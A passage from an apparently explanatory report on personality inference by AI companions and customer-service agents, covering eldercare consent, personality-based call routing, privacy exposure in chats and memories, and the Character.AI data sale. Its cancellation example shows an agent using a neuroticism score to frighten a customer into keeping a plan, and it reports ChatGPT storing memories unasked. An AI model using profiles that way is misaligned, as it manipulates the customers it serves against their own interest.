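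The history of his scores should have prevented this. Suppose extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and correlate at .8 over eight weeks, as scores from a good questionnaire would. Ordinary fluctuation would then produce a drop of 1.3 points or more in only about one person in 200, so something has probably happened to him. If the inferred scores correlate at only .2, about one person in ten would show such a drop, and it would mean little. The drop doesn't show that he has become an introvert in either case.

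The companion could instead ask him, "You've been quieter lately. Would you like some company, or shall I leave you in peace?" He can choose whether to mention his wife. If he does, the companion can remember that she died, avoid cheerful questions about her and offer to ring his daughter. The workshop participants in Irfan and colleagues' study wanted a companion to draw people out when they were lonely, but the introversion score led to the opposite.

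If the companion asks him, he may say that he's fine when he isn't. Asking may also be unwelcome, as Irfan and colleagues report that proactive features surprised or annoyed some ElliQ users. The companion should therefore ask rarely, and if he says "leave me in peace", it should not ask again for a week or two. If he says that he has stopped eating or doesn't want to go on living, he needs prompt help from a person.

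A talkativeness control, with settings such as quiet, normal and chatty, lets him choose without explaining himself. He can turn it down on their wedding anniversary and up again the next day. But a grieving man may not think to change it, and a low setting could hide that he is getting worse.

| Why he is quiet | The companion infers introversion | The companion asks him | He sets its talkativeness |
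|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | It withdraws when he may need company | He can choose company or peace | He can change it from day to day |
| Depression | It adapts to a symptom | He may admit it or deny it | A low setting may hide it |
| Hearing loss | It talks less, and he still can't hear | He may miss the question unless it also appears on a screen | He needs more volume, not less talk |
| He has always been quiet | It gets the manner right | It gets the manner right after one question | He chooses "quiet" once |

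Inferring personality from an older user's quietness gives a good result only if he has always been quiet, and in that case one question or one setting works as well. The best combination for him is a setting he can change at any time and an occasional question when his behaviour changes sharply.

The companion should also wait for an answer before changing how it treats him. Olatunji and colleagues distinguish robots that act only after the user agrees from robots that announce an action and carry it out unless the user objects. If a man has stopped answering, the second kind would treat his silence as permission.

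### Dependence and who sees the profile

An and colleagues found dependence among the concerns in older people's experiences with conversational agents. A companion that suits the widower well could make it easier for him not to ring anyone. An operator that measures success by minutes of conversation would count this as progress, so it should also record, with his agreement, whether he sees or speaks to other people as often as before. If he talks to the companion more and to other people less, the companion should suggest the bowls club more often, however introverted he seems.

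Family or carers may also see what a companion learns about its user, for example if a daughter set it up or a care home pays for it. LaRubbio (2025) reports that older people want assistants to learn about them but want to control what family and carers see, and would share more only if their health declined. In shared accommodation, other residents may overhear conversations, and *Older Adults’ Perceptions of AI Companions in Community Living Settings* argues that companions there must respect the group's privacy preferences as well as the individual's needs.

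Sharing trait scores with any of these people is a bad idea. A daughter who sees "neuroticism: high" may start to discount her father's complaints about chest pain, and a care home might label him a difficult resident. If he has agreed to it, the companion can instead tell his daughter when he has not answered it for two days, which is enough reason for her to visit. She can check that report, and it does not depend on any theory of his character.

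### Consent when memory or judgement is failing

General rules on consent apply to companions too, but an older person's ability to consent may change while the companion is in use. Someone who understood the personality profile in March may not remember in October that it exists. The ability to consent also depends on the decision, so a woman with early dementia may know that she wants the companion to talk less today but be unable to follow an explanation of what it infers about her and who can see those inferences.

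Failing memory also makes the usual remedies less effective. Irfan and colleagues' participants wanted to delete things a companion had learned, such as difficult situations with family members. To do that, a person has to remember telling the companion about them. An operator can help by having the companion tell the person from time to time what it has stored, and by deleting old entries automatically unless the person asks to keep them.

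It is best if the operator asks early, while the person can still weigh the choices, what the companion may infer, who may see it and what should happen if the person's memory gets worse. LaRubbio's findings suggest that some people would agree in advance to share more with family if their health declined. That doesn't mean they would also agree to personality profiling, so the operator needs to ask about it separately.

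Someone should later check that the person still understands what the companion infers, by asking them to explain it in their own words rather than answer yes or no. If they no longer can, the operator should switch the inference off. Reminders, music and calls to family can continue, because they don't need a trait score. A relative may have legal authority to decide, but relatives and care homes can benefit from a companion that keeps someone occupied, so their agreement should not override the person's visible distress or repeated refusals.

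## Judging the case for personality profiles in customer service

In customer service the conflict of interest is more direct than in a care home, because the company that runs the agent also takes the customer's money. The company and the customer usually both want a broken phone fixed quickly, but they may want different things when the customer is choosing a new one, disputing a bill or trying to leave.

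### Three ways to use a profile

The simplest use is to change the tone and detail of a reply. The operator adds trait scores to the LLM's instructions, with a rule such as "give every step to customers who score high on conscientiousness". The customer with the failing phone would then see a numbered checklist, while a less careful customer would see two sentences, and neither would know that the other version existed.

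A profile can also guide product recommendations. The company records what customers with similar scores have bought, and the agent offers those products first. If a customer's phone is beyond repair, the agent might list a folding model first for someone with a high openness score, and a model with a long warranty first for someone with a high conscientiousness score. The customer would see only the label "Recommended for you". Theory is an uncertain guide to what each customer will buy. *Using AI predicted personality to enhance advertising effectiveness* (Shumanov, Cooper and Ewing, 2021) found, in a study of 35,264 retail-bank customers, that people with some traits bought differently than existing theory would predict.

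The third use is routing, in which software sends a caller to a human adviser who has done well with similar people. For example, someone who talks a lot about feelings might reach an adviser who has a good record with such callers. The caller gets no sign that a profile was used.

### Experiments on matching

In *Making conversations with chatbots more personalized* (2021), Shumanov and Johnson tested personality matching on more than 57,000 real chatbot interactions. According to *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (2024), customers contacted a mobile-phone service about credit, balances and bills, and each was randomly given a chatbot with either an extravert's or an introvert's vocabulary. A classifier labelled each customer as an introvert or an extravert after the conversation. Customers whose label matched the chatbot's personality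 talked to it longer and bought more recharges, though Shumanov and Johnson limit the benefit to "interactions involving social gain".

Their abstract reports a positive impact but not its size. With 57,000 interactions, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If half of them were matches, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

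A bigger problem is that the classifier labelled customers only after they had talked to the chatbot. The experiment assigned the chatbot's manner at random, but the match was not random, because the conversation could affect the customer's label. People often pick up the vocabulary of whoever they are talking to. A customer who enjoyed a lively chat may have started to write like an extravert and so counted as a match, in which case engagement caused the match rather than resulting from it. An operator repeating the experiment should score customers on text they wrote before the chat.

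In *Birds of a feather flock together*, participants rated their own extraversion, which avoids this problem. Both extraverts and introverts were more satisfied with a product-recommendation chatbot that matched their own personality. That conflicts with Eder and colleagues' finding that introverts trusted an extraverted agent slightly more. Satisfied participants also thought more highly of the product, although a chatbot's manner does not affect the product's quality.

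An experiment at Delft University of Technology found no benefit from matching, but it could have missed a moderate one. Harianto (2018), in *Personalized Personality Virtual Agents*, showed people a video of a customer asking an online shop's chatbot for help with a birthday present. The chatbot had five versions, each with a different combination of high and low traits. Harianto had to discard the first round of data because 139 of the 333 participants had finished too fast and the rest had answered the personality questionnaire too inconsistently (Cronbach's alpha was between .42 and .68). Many were not native English speakers and may have misunderstood the statements.

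The second round used a shorter video and a simpler questionnaire, and 137 people remained after Harianto again removed the fastest respondents. Matching had no significant effect on trust, perceived risk or intention to buy. But only 18 people counted as matched, because a match required the same pattern as the chatbot on all five traits. With groups of 18 and 119, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in purchase intention only if the difference was about one point or more on the seven-point scale, which would be a very large effect.

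Harianto's scripts also show why copying a customer's traits can be a bad idea. The neurotic chatbot tells its customer, "I'm still a new technology, don't expect much from me!" Someone who is afraid of losing their photographs needs a calmer agent. One participant enjoyed the lively manner but added that if answers took that long in future, "I'd rather do it myself".

### LLM sales agents with simulated customers

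Two recent studies tested LLM sales agents on simulated customers, so they can suggest hypotheses but cannot show how real customers would react. In *Exploring Personality-Aware Interactions in Salesperson Dialogue Agents* (2025), the agent succeeded with 50% of "intuitive" users and 44% of "sensing" users, which are opposite categories in the Myers-Briggs personality test. The paper describes some types as "more easily guided". However, its overall success rate of 42.05% is inconsistent with these figures if every user belonged to one category or the other, because the overall rate would then be between 44% and 50%.

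*SmartSalesBench* (2026) paired five LLM agents with 12 fictional phone buyers, and success rates ranged from about 17% to 52%. Most of this variation seems to come from who the buyer is and what they need to know, so it is weaker evidence for pairing customers with the right agent than it looks. Four of the five agents did almost equally well with the same buyer, an Apple loyalist, at 50.1% to 51.8%. One of those four, the call-centre agent, succeeded only 17.3% of the time with a business owner who was worried about downtime. An agent could give a better answer about downtime without a personality profile.

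### Routing callers to human advisers

Personality-based routing has been on the market for more than a decade. Dix (2017), in *Using personality profiling to make call centers more efficient*, interviewed Andy Traba, a vice president of Mattersight, about the company's system. The system records and transcribes a call, infers the caller's style from the language and stores the result under the phone number. When someone calls from that number again, the software looks up the style in about 50 milliseconds and picks the available adviser with the best record with that style. The six styles come from Taibi Kahler's Process Communication Model, not the Big Five. By 2017 the database held over 100 million numbers, and calls to one client could guide routing for another. Because profiles are stored by phone number, family members who share a phone could end up sharing a profile.

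The Israeli company NICE agreed to buy Mattersight for $90 million, according to Globes' *NICE Systems buys US cloud analytics co Mattersight*. NICE built its Enlighten AI Routing on Mattersight's system, and NICE's *AI Routing* states that the product uses the Process Communication Model.

The companies claim large gains. Traba claimed improvements of 5% to 40% in whatever the client wanted to improve. A colleague said in Smart Customer Service's *Call Center Routing May Soon Have Something in Common with Online Dating* that talk time fell by 10% to 15% and satisfaction rose by 20% to 25%. *Agent Customer Matching, Behavioral Profile Pairing*, from the rival company Behavioral Signals, reports 29.2% more debt restructurings at a financial institution. It compared one team that received calls through AI routing with another that received them at random, so the difference could also come from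 the people in the teams.

Clients' experience provides some support for using personality profiles. Collins, in *Personality Matters in Customer Service*, describes a 60-day pilot with 80 advisers at CVS Health, in which a third of calls went to advisers at random for comparison. After 30 days, CVS decided to extend the system to all its customer-care sites. The decision shows that CVS was convinced, but Mattersight presented the figures, and none of these results was measured independently.

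Mattersight usually tested its routing by switching it on and off in turn, for example for two hours each, over 30 to 60 days. This was better than a simple before-and-after comparison. An operator that copies the test should vary the schedule. A four-hour cycle repeats exactly six times a day, so if it ran without a break, the routing would be on at the same hours every day, and the effect of quieter hours could be mistaken for an effect of the routing.

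Even a perfect on/off test measures the effect of the whole system, which also uses advisers' past performance and other data. To find out what personality contributes, the company needs a third condition in which the software works as usual but callers' personality profiles are shuffled among them. If the improvement persists with shuffled profiles, the company can delete the profiles and keep the routing.

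### How the measure decides the verdict

Shumanov and Johnson counted longer conversations as a success, while Mattersight counted shorter ones. Either measure can suit the company, but neither shows whether the customer's problem was solved. NICE lets clients choose the target, such as satisfaction, first-call resolution, retention or sales. The same software can therefore work for or against the customer, depending on a setting the customer never sees.

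| Measure | An improvement helps the customer if | It may not help if |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resolution | The fault is fixed sooner | The company closes the case too early |
| Repeat contacts | The fault stays fixed | The customer has given up |
| Length of one call | The same solution takes less time | The adviser rushes and the customer has to call again |
| Sales | The product meets a need | The customer did not need it |
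| Retention | The contract still suits the customer | Leaving was difficult |

Suppose that support calls last ten minutes and 10% of customers have to call a second time, so the average customer spends 11 minutes on the phone. A new system cuts calls to nine minutes, but 30% of customers now have to call again, which raises the average to 11.7 minutes. The company could truthfully advertise that its calls are 10% shorter, although its customers would spend about 6% more time on the phone.

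Time to resolution and repeat contacts best reflect the customer's interest, especially if the company also asks a week later whether the problem is solved. The financial return, however, comes mainly from sales and retention. Gillespie (2015), a Mattersight client, used the company's system on calls from customers who might leave and reviewed it in *PBR Works in Retention*. The system increased retained revenue, but Gillespie found the cost harder to justify for ordinary customer care.

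### An anxious customer who wants to cancel

Suppose the customer with the failing phone pays $10 a month for a repair plan and writes, "I'd like to cancel. I'm worried about money and I don't want any surprise charges." The customer's profile shows high neuroticism.

An agent could use the profile to explain things more clearly, by confirming that the plan has ended, that there is nothing more to pay and that repairs are covered until the 30th. It could also use the same profile to apply pressure, perhaps without saying anything false: "Are you sure? If your battery dies next week, a repair could cost $200, and you could lose your photos."

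Suppose 100 such customers ask to cancel, and 10 stay after the clear explanation but 40 after the warning. The warning brings in an extra $300 a month, so a company that judges its agent by retention will choose it. If the company instead counted how many of the 40 wrote again to cancel, or asked them a month later whether they had got what they wanted, it might choose the clear explanation.

A warning can also be in the customer's interest. If the plan would pay for the battery that is failing now, the customer should get the repair before cancelling. But the agent should point this out once to anyone with a pending fault, whatever their personality. The clear explanation does not need the profile either, because the customer has already mentioned being worried about charges. In this case the profile adds little to the helpful reply, but the company could use it to identify customers whom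 a frightening reply is likely to sway.

### Asking one question instead

Before it explains a repair, the agent could ask, "Would you like a quick answer or every step?" Suppose that half of customers prefer each style and that 90% of those who answer get the one that suits them. The others get a default that suits half of them. If a share q of customers answers, the share who get the right style is:

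0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

At q = 10%, this equals the 54% accuracy of scores from Peters and colleagues' plain assistant, and at q = 38%, it equals the 65% for the chatbot that secretly rated people. The comparison makes inference look better than it is, because those percentages are for placing people on the correct side of a trait's median, and a trait is only a rough guide to the style someone wants.

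Customers can even prefer advisers whose personalities differ from their own. CX Central's *Is matching customers to call centre agents a new ethical dilemma?* reports a survey in which most consumers described themselves as warm and caring, but 70% wanted an adviser who was either "dedicated & conscientious" or "logical & specific". Routing these consumers to advisers like themselves would disappoint many of them.

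Asking also reveals what the customer needs today. Someone who normally wants every detail may want a quick answer when their train is about to leave. The agent can save the customer's choice as a stated preference, with a button to change it, so it doesn't have to ask every time. To recommend a phone, it can ask what the customer uses one for, and it can let callers choose between a quick fix and someone who will talk the problem through. Inferring these preferences instead saves customers only a few seconds.

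### Unequal service

Adapting the tone does little harm if everyone gets the same information, but some plans for personality profiles would change the information too. Traba told Dix that Mattersight was working on bots that adapt to a caller's style, and that they "should not be delivering facts and figures to a connector". Connectors care most about feelings, and Traba said 75% of them in North America are women. If half the callers are women, women would be three times as likely as men to get fewer facts. For another style, the "original", Traba recommended selling a product on its uniqueness because such people do not necessarily care about the price or the warranty, but they still have to pay the price and may need the warranty.

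Routing also decides who gets the best advisers, since there aren't enough for everyone. Traba argued that sending a caller to the second-best adviser, if that person suits the caller, keeps the best one free for somebody else. This works if the profile is right, but a caller with a wrong profile gets a weaker adviser for no reason and has no way of knowing. Companies may also have priorities other than fit. Bain describes routing engines that rate each customer by "value to the company", and CCW Digital lists household income and affluence among the attributes used to match callers to staff. A system designed to increase sales could learn to give the best advisers to the customers with the most to spend.

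Personality profiles can raise an agent's average success rate while making its service worse for some customers. Suppose an agent solves 80% of problems for all customers. After it starts using profiles, it solves 84% for 800 customers but 74% for the other 200. The overall rate rises to 82%, so a report to management would show an improvement.

An operator should keep prices, refunds, facts and access to a human the same for every profile, and compare resolution rates and repeat contacts by age, gender, income and trait score. It can also test the agent by sending it the same complaint in several styles, from apologetic to blunt. If the blunt version gets a refund and the apologetic one gets a voucher, the agent is giving agreeable customers less for the same complaint.

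## Finding out what conversations and stored profiles reveal

Even an operator that serves all its customers equally can harm them if their chats or profiles reach someone else. Companies often try to reduce this risk by removing names and contact details from the text. But the customer with the failing phone wrote 50 words without giving a name, age, address or diagnosis, so there is almost nothing to remove, and an LLM could still score the customer for neuroticism.

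This makes inference a separate privacy problem. People can usually protect a sensitive fact by not mentioning it, but they can't withhold a trait that way because they don't know which words a program will treat as evidence. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, distinguish disclosure, what users communicate, from exposure, what a system can recover from it. The customer disclosed a fear of losing some photographs but never decided to share how they react to most things, which a neuroticism score estimates.

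### What remains after redaction

Zaman and Garimella, whose Llama model misclassified half of the women in their study as men, also measured how often people openly reveal personal information. Of 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT, 34.5% contained personal information. Few of those messages directly stated age (1.5%) or gender (0.3%). Mental state, personality or mood appeared in 11.6% of them, or about 4% of all messages.

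The researchers had the LLM remove every message in which users stated details such as their age, gender, religion or ethnicity, then guess such details from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores were .76 for gender, .86 for country and .51 for age group. A program that always named the most common group would have scored .52, .26 and .23, respectively.

Some of this success came from obvious clues, such as Brazilians writing in Portuguese. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers deleted the names of people and places, since its methods section describes using that step only to count disclosures. When the model got a user's gender right, it needed a median of only the first 5% of their history, but for women the median was 20%. The 5% figure may partly reflect a tendency to guess male, because a model that assumes everyone is a man would be right about every man immediately.

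The study did not cover personality. Traits are probably harder to infer from ordinary requests, given the low correlations for Peters and colleagues' plain assistant. But redaction protects traits even less than it protects age or gender. A filter can delete a statement like "I'm a 22-year-old student", but few people ever state how conscientious they are, so there is little for it to delete.

Chats also deserve at least as much protection as search histories. Zaman and Garimella had both for 212 of the Indian users. ChatGPT histories were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference, while Google or YouTube searches were better for gender, religion and income.

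### What a conversation about mental health exposes

Wang and colleagues used 240 simulated conversations, because collecting real ones along with people's medical details would have created privacy risks. Each simulation started from a profile in a US health survey. Claude played the person and was instructed to treat personal information as private by default, while GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that had not seen the profile. GPT-5.4 then read the transcript and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and history of counselling, making up to three guesses for each.

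On average, GPT-5.4 found evidence about nine of the 21 facts. Its top guess was right for about seven of them, or 33% of the profile, and one of its three guesses was right for 8.5, or 41%. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. In the worst case, it described a 43-year-old medical practitioner who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year. People in greater distress were no more exposed than others, and conversation length made little difference.

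These figures probably overstate what real users reveal about their mental health. GPT-5.4 found evidence of how depressed someone was in 86% of the simulated conversations but only 27% of real counselling transcripts. Claude also had instructions to let the person's distress score affect their mood. That score had only three levels, so three guesses would almost always include the right one. The top guess was right 65% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The simulations understate how often people reveal some other facts, since real clients revealed their sex far more often.

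The study also doesn't separate what the simulated people stated from what GPT-5.4 inferred, so it cannot show how much more information they could have kept private by saying less.

### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

A chatbot's memory makes exposure easier by condensing long conversations into short notes that anyone with access can read. Dash and colleagues examined such notes in data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained it under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The data from 65 of these users contained a total of 2,050 memories. In the conversations that produced them, ChatGPT wrote a memory after about one prompt in eleven.

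ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without a detectable request from the user. The researchers looked for requests by searching the preceding messages for words such as "remember", "note that" and "save". This search would miss a request like "from now on, call me Sam", but such requests would have to be very common to change this result much. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

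Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label each memory. It labeled 28% of memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, the GDPR's term for especially sensitive information such as health or religion. Thirty-five percent of participants had a memory about their health, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless users ask. The labels are approximate. On a sample of 100 memories, two researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%. The 28% may also be too low, because the GDPR's definition of personal data covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which could include every memory attached to a named account.

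GPT-4o also classified 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, meaning information about mental states, including emotions, desires, intentions, beliefs and knowledge. Of these memories, 73% contained desires (which include preferences and goals), 16% intentions, 14% emotions and 11% beliefs. Under this definition, "User likes Nirvana", one of the memories in the data, would count as psychological information, as would a note that someone hadn't known what a Gantt chart was.

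The 52% figure is a share of memories, not of people, and none of the categories is a personality trait, Big Five or otherwise. A news account would therefore be wrong to say that ChatGPT holds personality profiles of half its users. The figure also depends on GPT-4o's labels, though the researchers agreed with them 93% of the time.

Still, many of the memories describe something more lasting than a mood, such as goals and plans, which Dash and colleagues place between passing states and stable traits. The 65 users averaged about 32 memories each, and anyone who obtained them could ask an LLM to turn them into trait scores. The study did not test how accurate those scores would be.

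Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users said. They measured this by how many of a memory's words appear in the user's history. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47%. Some matches are coincidences because a long history contains most common words. The history also included earlier memories, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one.

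GPT-4o's judgement of whether each memory followed from the history is more informative. GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. In other cases ChatGPT inferred more than the history supported. For example, the user it recorded as liking Nirvana had only asked for bands like Nirvana.

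### What chatbot sites send to other companies

The web page where people chat can also send information elsewhere. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded what the browser sent.

Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent information to at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that reconstructs what visitors to a site saw and did. The privacy policies of all three name some outside companies but not Clarity. Fifteen chatbots sent the web address or identifier of the chat to advertising, analytics or social media companies. An address lets a recipient connect several pieces of information to the same conversation, but it reveals the text only if outsiders can open the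 link.

Some sites also sent details that identified the user. When the page loaded, Claude and Mistral sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, which supplies their customer-support widget. Perplexity and SeaArt sent other companies a hashed email address, which is a code computed from the address. The same address always produces the same code, so a company that receives that code from several sites can recognise the same person.

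Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, and in that mode Jazlan and colleagues saw no conversation content or user identity reach an outside company.

Testing each chatbot with one prompt can show that a transfer happens, but not how often. The researchers also did not find that any recipient infers personality, and they could not see what a chatbot company's own servers pass on later. The result still matters to the phone maker because, if its web team installed a session-replay tool to improve the online shop, that tool may now be recording support chats too.

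### Where a profile can travel

The table shows how other people could obtain a profile from the phone maker, and what they could do with it.

| Recipient | A possible route | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Trackers, or a sale of advertising aimed at certain customers | Wording an offer to suit an anxious customer |
| Employer | A data broker | Rejecting an applicant with a low conscientiousness score |
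| Insurer | A data broker, or a partnership to sell phone insurance | Charging more to someone who seems careless |
| Thief | A break-in at the phone maker or one of its suppliers | Writing a fake warning about lost photographs |
| New owner | A merger or bankruptcy sale | Any of the above, or uses that nobody has planned yet |

The advertising route is the easiest to imagine, since ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot already carry advertisements, as Jazlan and colleagues note. Zaman and Garimella warn that companies could use inferences from chats to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing, but they don't report a known case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* also warns, without giving cases, that intimate chats could attract criminals and the police.

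An agent that can send messages can also disclose personal information without anyone stealing or selling it. The Forum gives the example of a system that reveals a user's health status in a message to a work colleague.

A profile is also easier to pass on than a conversation. An employer is unlikely to read 93 of an applicant's chats, but it can sort 500 applicants by a single score in seconds. It might never see the chats behind the score, so it would not know that an applicant's low conscientiousness score came from their worst week.

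### The sale of Character.AI users' chats

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, shows how a company's promises about data can become harder to keep when it runs out of money. One of its "therapist" characters told testers from two consumer groups that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

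Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

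In mid-November a new bidder appeared, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was only a day old when the company chose it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the bidder's first deal depended on a court order to move the chats without asking users for consent again. The company later disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

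Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The planned sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, along with the risk scores the company gave users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked. The attorneys general also quoted that policy, which said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

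If the company also described its policy accurately, the policy promised not to sell users' data but included a clause that let the data pass to whoever bought the business. The auction would have surprised users who remembered only the promise.

On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform. The bid was over $32 million in cash and other consideration, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. It also says that no under-18 users' accounts or data will go to the buyer. As of 5 December,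 the court had not approved the sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Leaving out minors' data addresses one of the attorneys general's main demands, although the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult could still be transferred. For adults, the announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but mentions no specific duty to honour deletion requests.

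The dispute is about chats and risk scores, not Big Five profiles. But a buyer with the chats could produce trait scores at any time, perhaps with a better LLM than the original company had. If an operator decides against personality inference but keeps every transcript, its next owner could reverse that decision.

### How a false profile causes harm

An inaccurate inference method can also threaten privacy, because a recipient who believes a false profile will still act on it.

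Suppose a broker sells an insurer a list of the 10% of the phone maker's customers with the highest inferred neuroticism, and the insurer refuses to cover anyone on it. For every 1,000 customers, it refuses 100. If the scores were as weak as those from Peters and colleagues' plain assistant, about 42 of those 100 would report below-median neuroticism. If the scores were as good as those from the chatbot that secretly rated people, about 20 would. Better accuracy therefore means that more of the people refused are correctly labelled, but they suffer because of information they never agreed to share.

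Errors are also concentrated in particular groups. Zaman and Garimella's model placed about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, partly because it associated technical skill with Western countries. A phone maker that relied on such guesses might quote American warranty terms to a customer in Lahore.

False statements about a person are hard to spot among true ones. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, about two of GPT-5.4's nine top guesses per conversation were wrong. Someone who receives such guesses and knows that the person's age and job are correct may also believe a false claim about depression. To disprove it, the person may have to reveal real medical details.

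### Auditing the data

An operator can find out what its agent reveals by following a test customer's data from the first message to deletion. The phone maker should create a customer with an invented name and a new email address, and have this customer mention a phrase that appears nowhere else, such as "the turquoise walrus album". Someone who did not build the system should then work through five lists.

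1. **Inputs.** List everything the agent receives, including attachments, earlier chats, purchase records and the time and place of each message. Compare the list with the data that actually reaches the LLM, because developers often add fields and forget them.
2. **Inferences.** Search databases and LLM instructions for trait names, and also for "anxious", "difficult" or "likely to leave", since a personality judgement can hide in a free-text note. Then have an LLM infer traits from redacted chats by volunteers who have filled in a questionnaire. This shows what an outsider could learn even if the company calculates no scores itself.
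3. **Storage.** Search for the made-up phrase in every system, including backups, error logs, spreadsheets and data set aside for training. Look up the customer's account number as well, because a trait score does not contain the phrase.
4. **Recipients.** Record what the browser sends during a chat, as Jazlan and colleagues did, and search it for the phrase and the email address in plain, encoded and hashed form. The browser does not show transfers between servers, so check server logs and suppliers' contracts too. Ask who inside the company can open a profile, and what would happen to it if the company were sold.
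5. **Deletion.** Delete the customer and repeat the searches. Start a new chat from the same email address to see whether the agent remembers the album. Ask each recipient to confirm that it has deleted its copy, and record when the last backup expires.

The results should go into one register with a row for each item. The entries below are illustrative.

| Item | Source | Stored in | Recipients | Deleted |
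|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | Customer | Support database and backups | LLM supplier, session-replay company | After 90 days, backups after 180 |
| Neuroticism score of 3.9 | LLM, from the transcript | Customer record | Marketing department | Never |
| "Worries about losing data" | LLM, from the transcript | Agent's memory | Every later support chat | When the account closes |

Together, the rows show a problem that might not be obvious from any one of them, which is that the score will be kept longer than the transcript. After 180 days, the marketing department can still see that the customer scored 3.9 for neuroticism, but nobody can check that the number came from one message about a faulty battery.

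## Testing whether a profile makes an agent manipulative

As the cancellation example showed, a company can use the same neuroticism score to explain a repair plan more clearly or to frighten the customer into paying for it. Whether an agent is manipulative therefore depends on how its reply influences the customer and how much the profile adds to the reply's success, not just on whether it has a profile.

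### Service, persuasion and manipulation

An agent provides a service when it helps users do what they came to do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence people's beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. If the agent points out that the plan costs $10 a month and a new battery costs $200, it is trying to persuade, but the customer can check both prices and decide.

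Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. An agent might invent a deadline so that a customer doesn't stop to think, or find out what the customer fears most and mention it whenever they hesitate. Manipulation often depends on concealment, because people who recognise a trick can usually resist it.

Under the main competing definition, the concealment itself makes a message manipulative. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls it arguably manipulative to fit messages to people's personalities "without user awareness or control" to persuade them better. On this view, such a message is manipulative even if its arguments are good. The table applies both definitions to four messages from the phone maker.

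| Message | Does it exploit the customer's judgement? | Does it hide the targeting? |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered checklist, sent because the customer scored high on conscientiousness | No | Yes |
| "You could lose your photos", repeated because the customer scored high on neuroticism | Yes | Yes |
| The same repeated warning, with a note explaining why the customer sees it | Yes | No |
| A notice to every customer with a pending fault that the plan would cover it | No | No |

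If concealment is the test, the checklist is manipulative, but a message that frightens anxious people is not, as long as the company prints underneath why they received it. Both results seem wrong, so exploitation is the better test of a reply. Hidden profiling can still wrong the customer who gets the checklist, but that wrong is a breach of privacy rather than manipulation. The exploitation test is harder to apply, because an auditor can see whether a company told its customers about the targeting, but not whether a message bypassed their judgement.

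Psychology helps only a little in testing whether an agent is manipulative. Hölbling and colleagues describe the Elaboration Likelihood Model, in which people either think through a message's arguments or rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility and the feelings the message arouses. Manipulation usually relies on such cues, but so do harmless messages such as friendly greetings, so the cues alone don't show that an agent is manipulative.

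An agent can manipulate someone without harming them. If it terrified a man into a medical check-up he needed, it would still have manipulated him. Harm does make manipulation worse. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, warn that targeting people could "covertly exploit weaknesses in their character" and lead them to act against their own interest. They give the example of advertising online casinos to people with traits associated with pathological gambling.

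### Cambridge Analytica and the Facebook experiments

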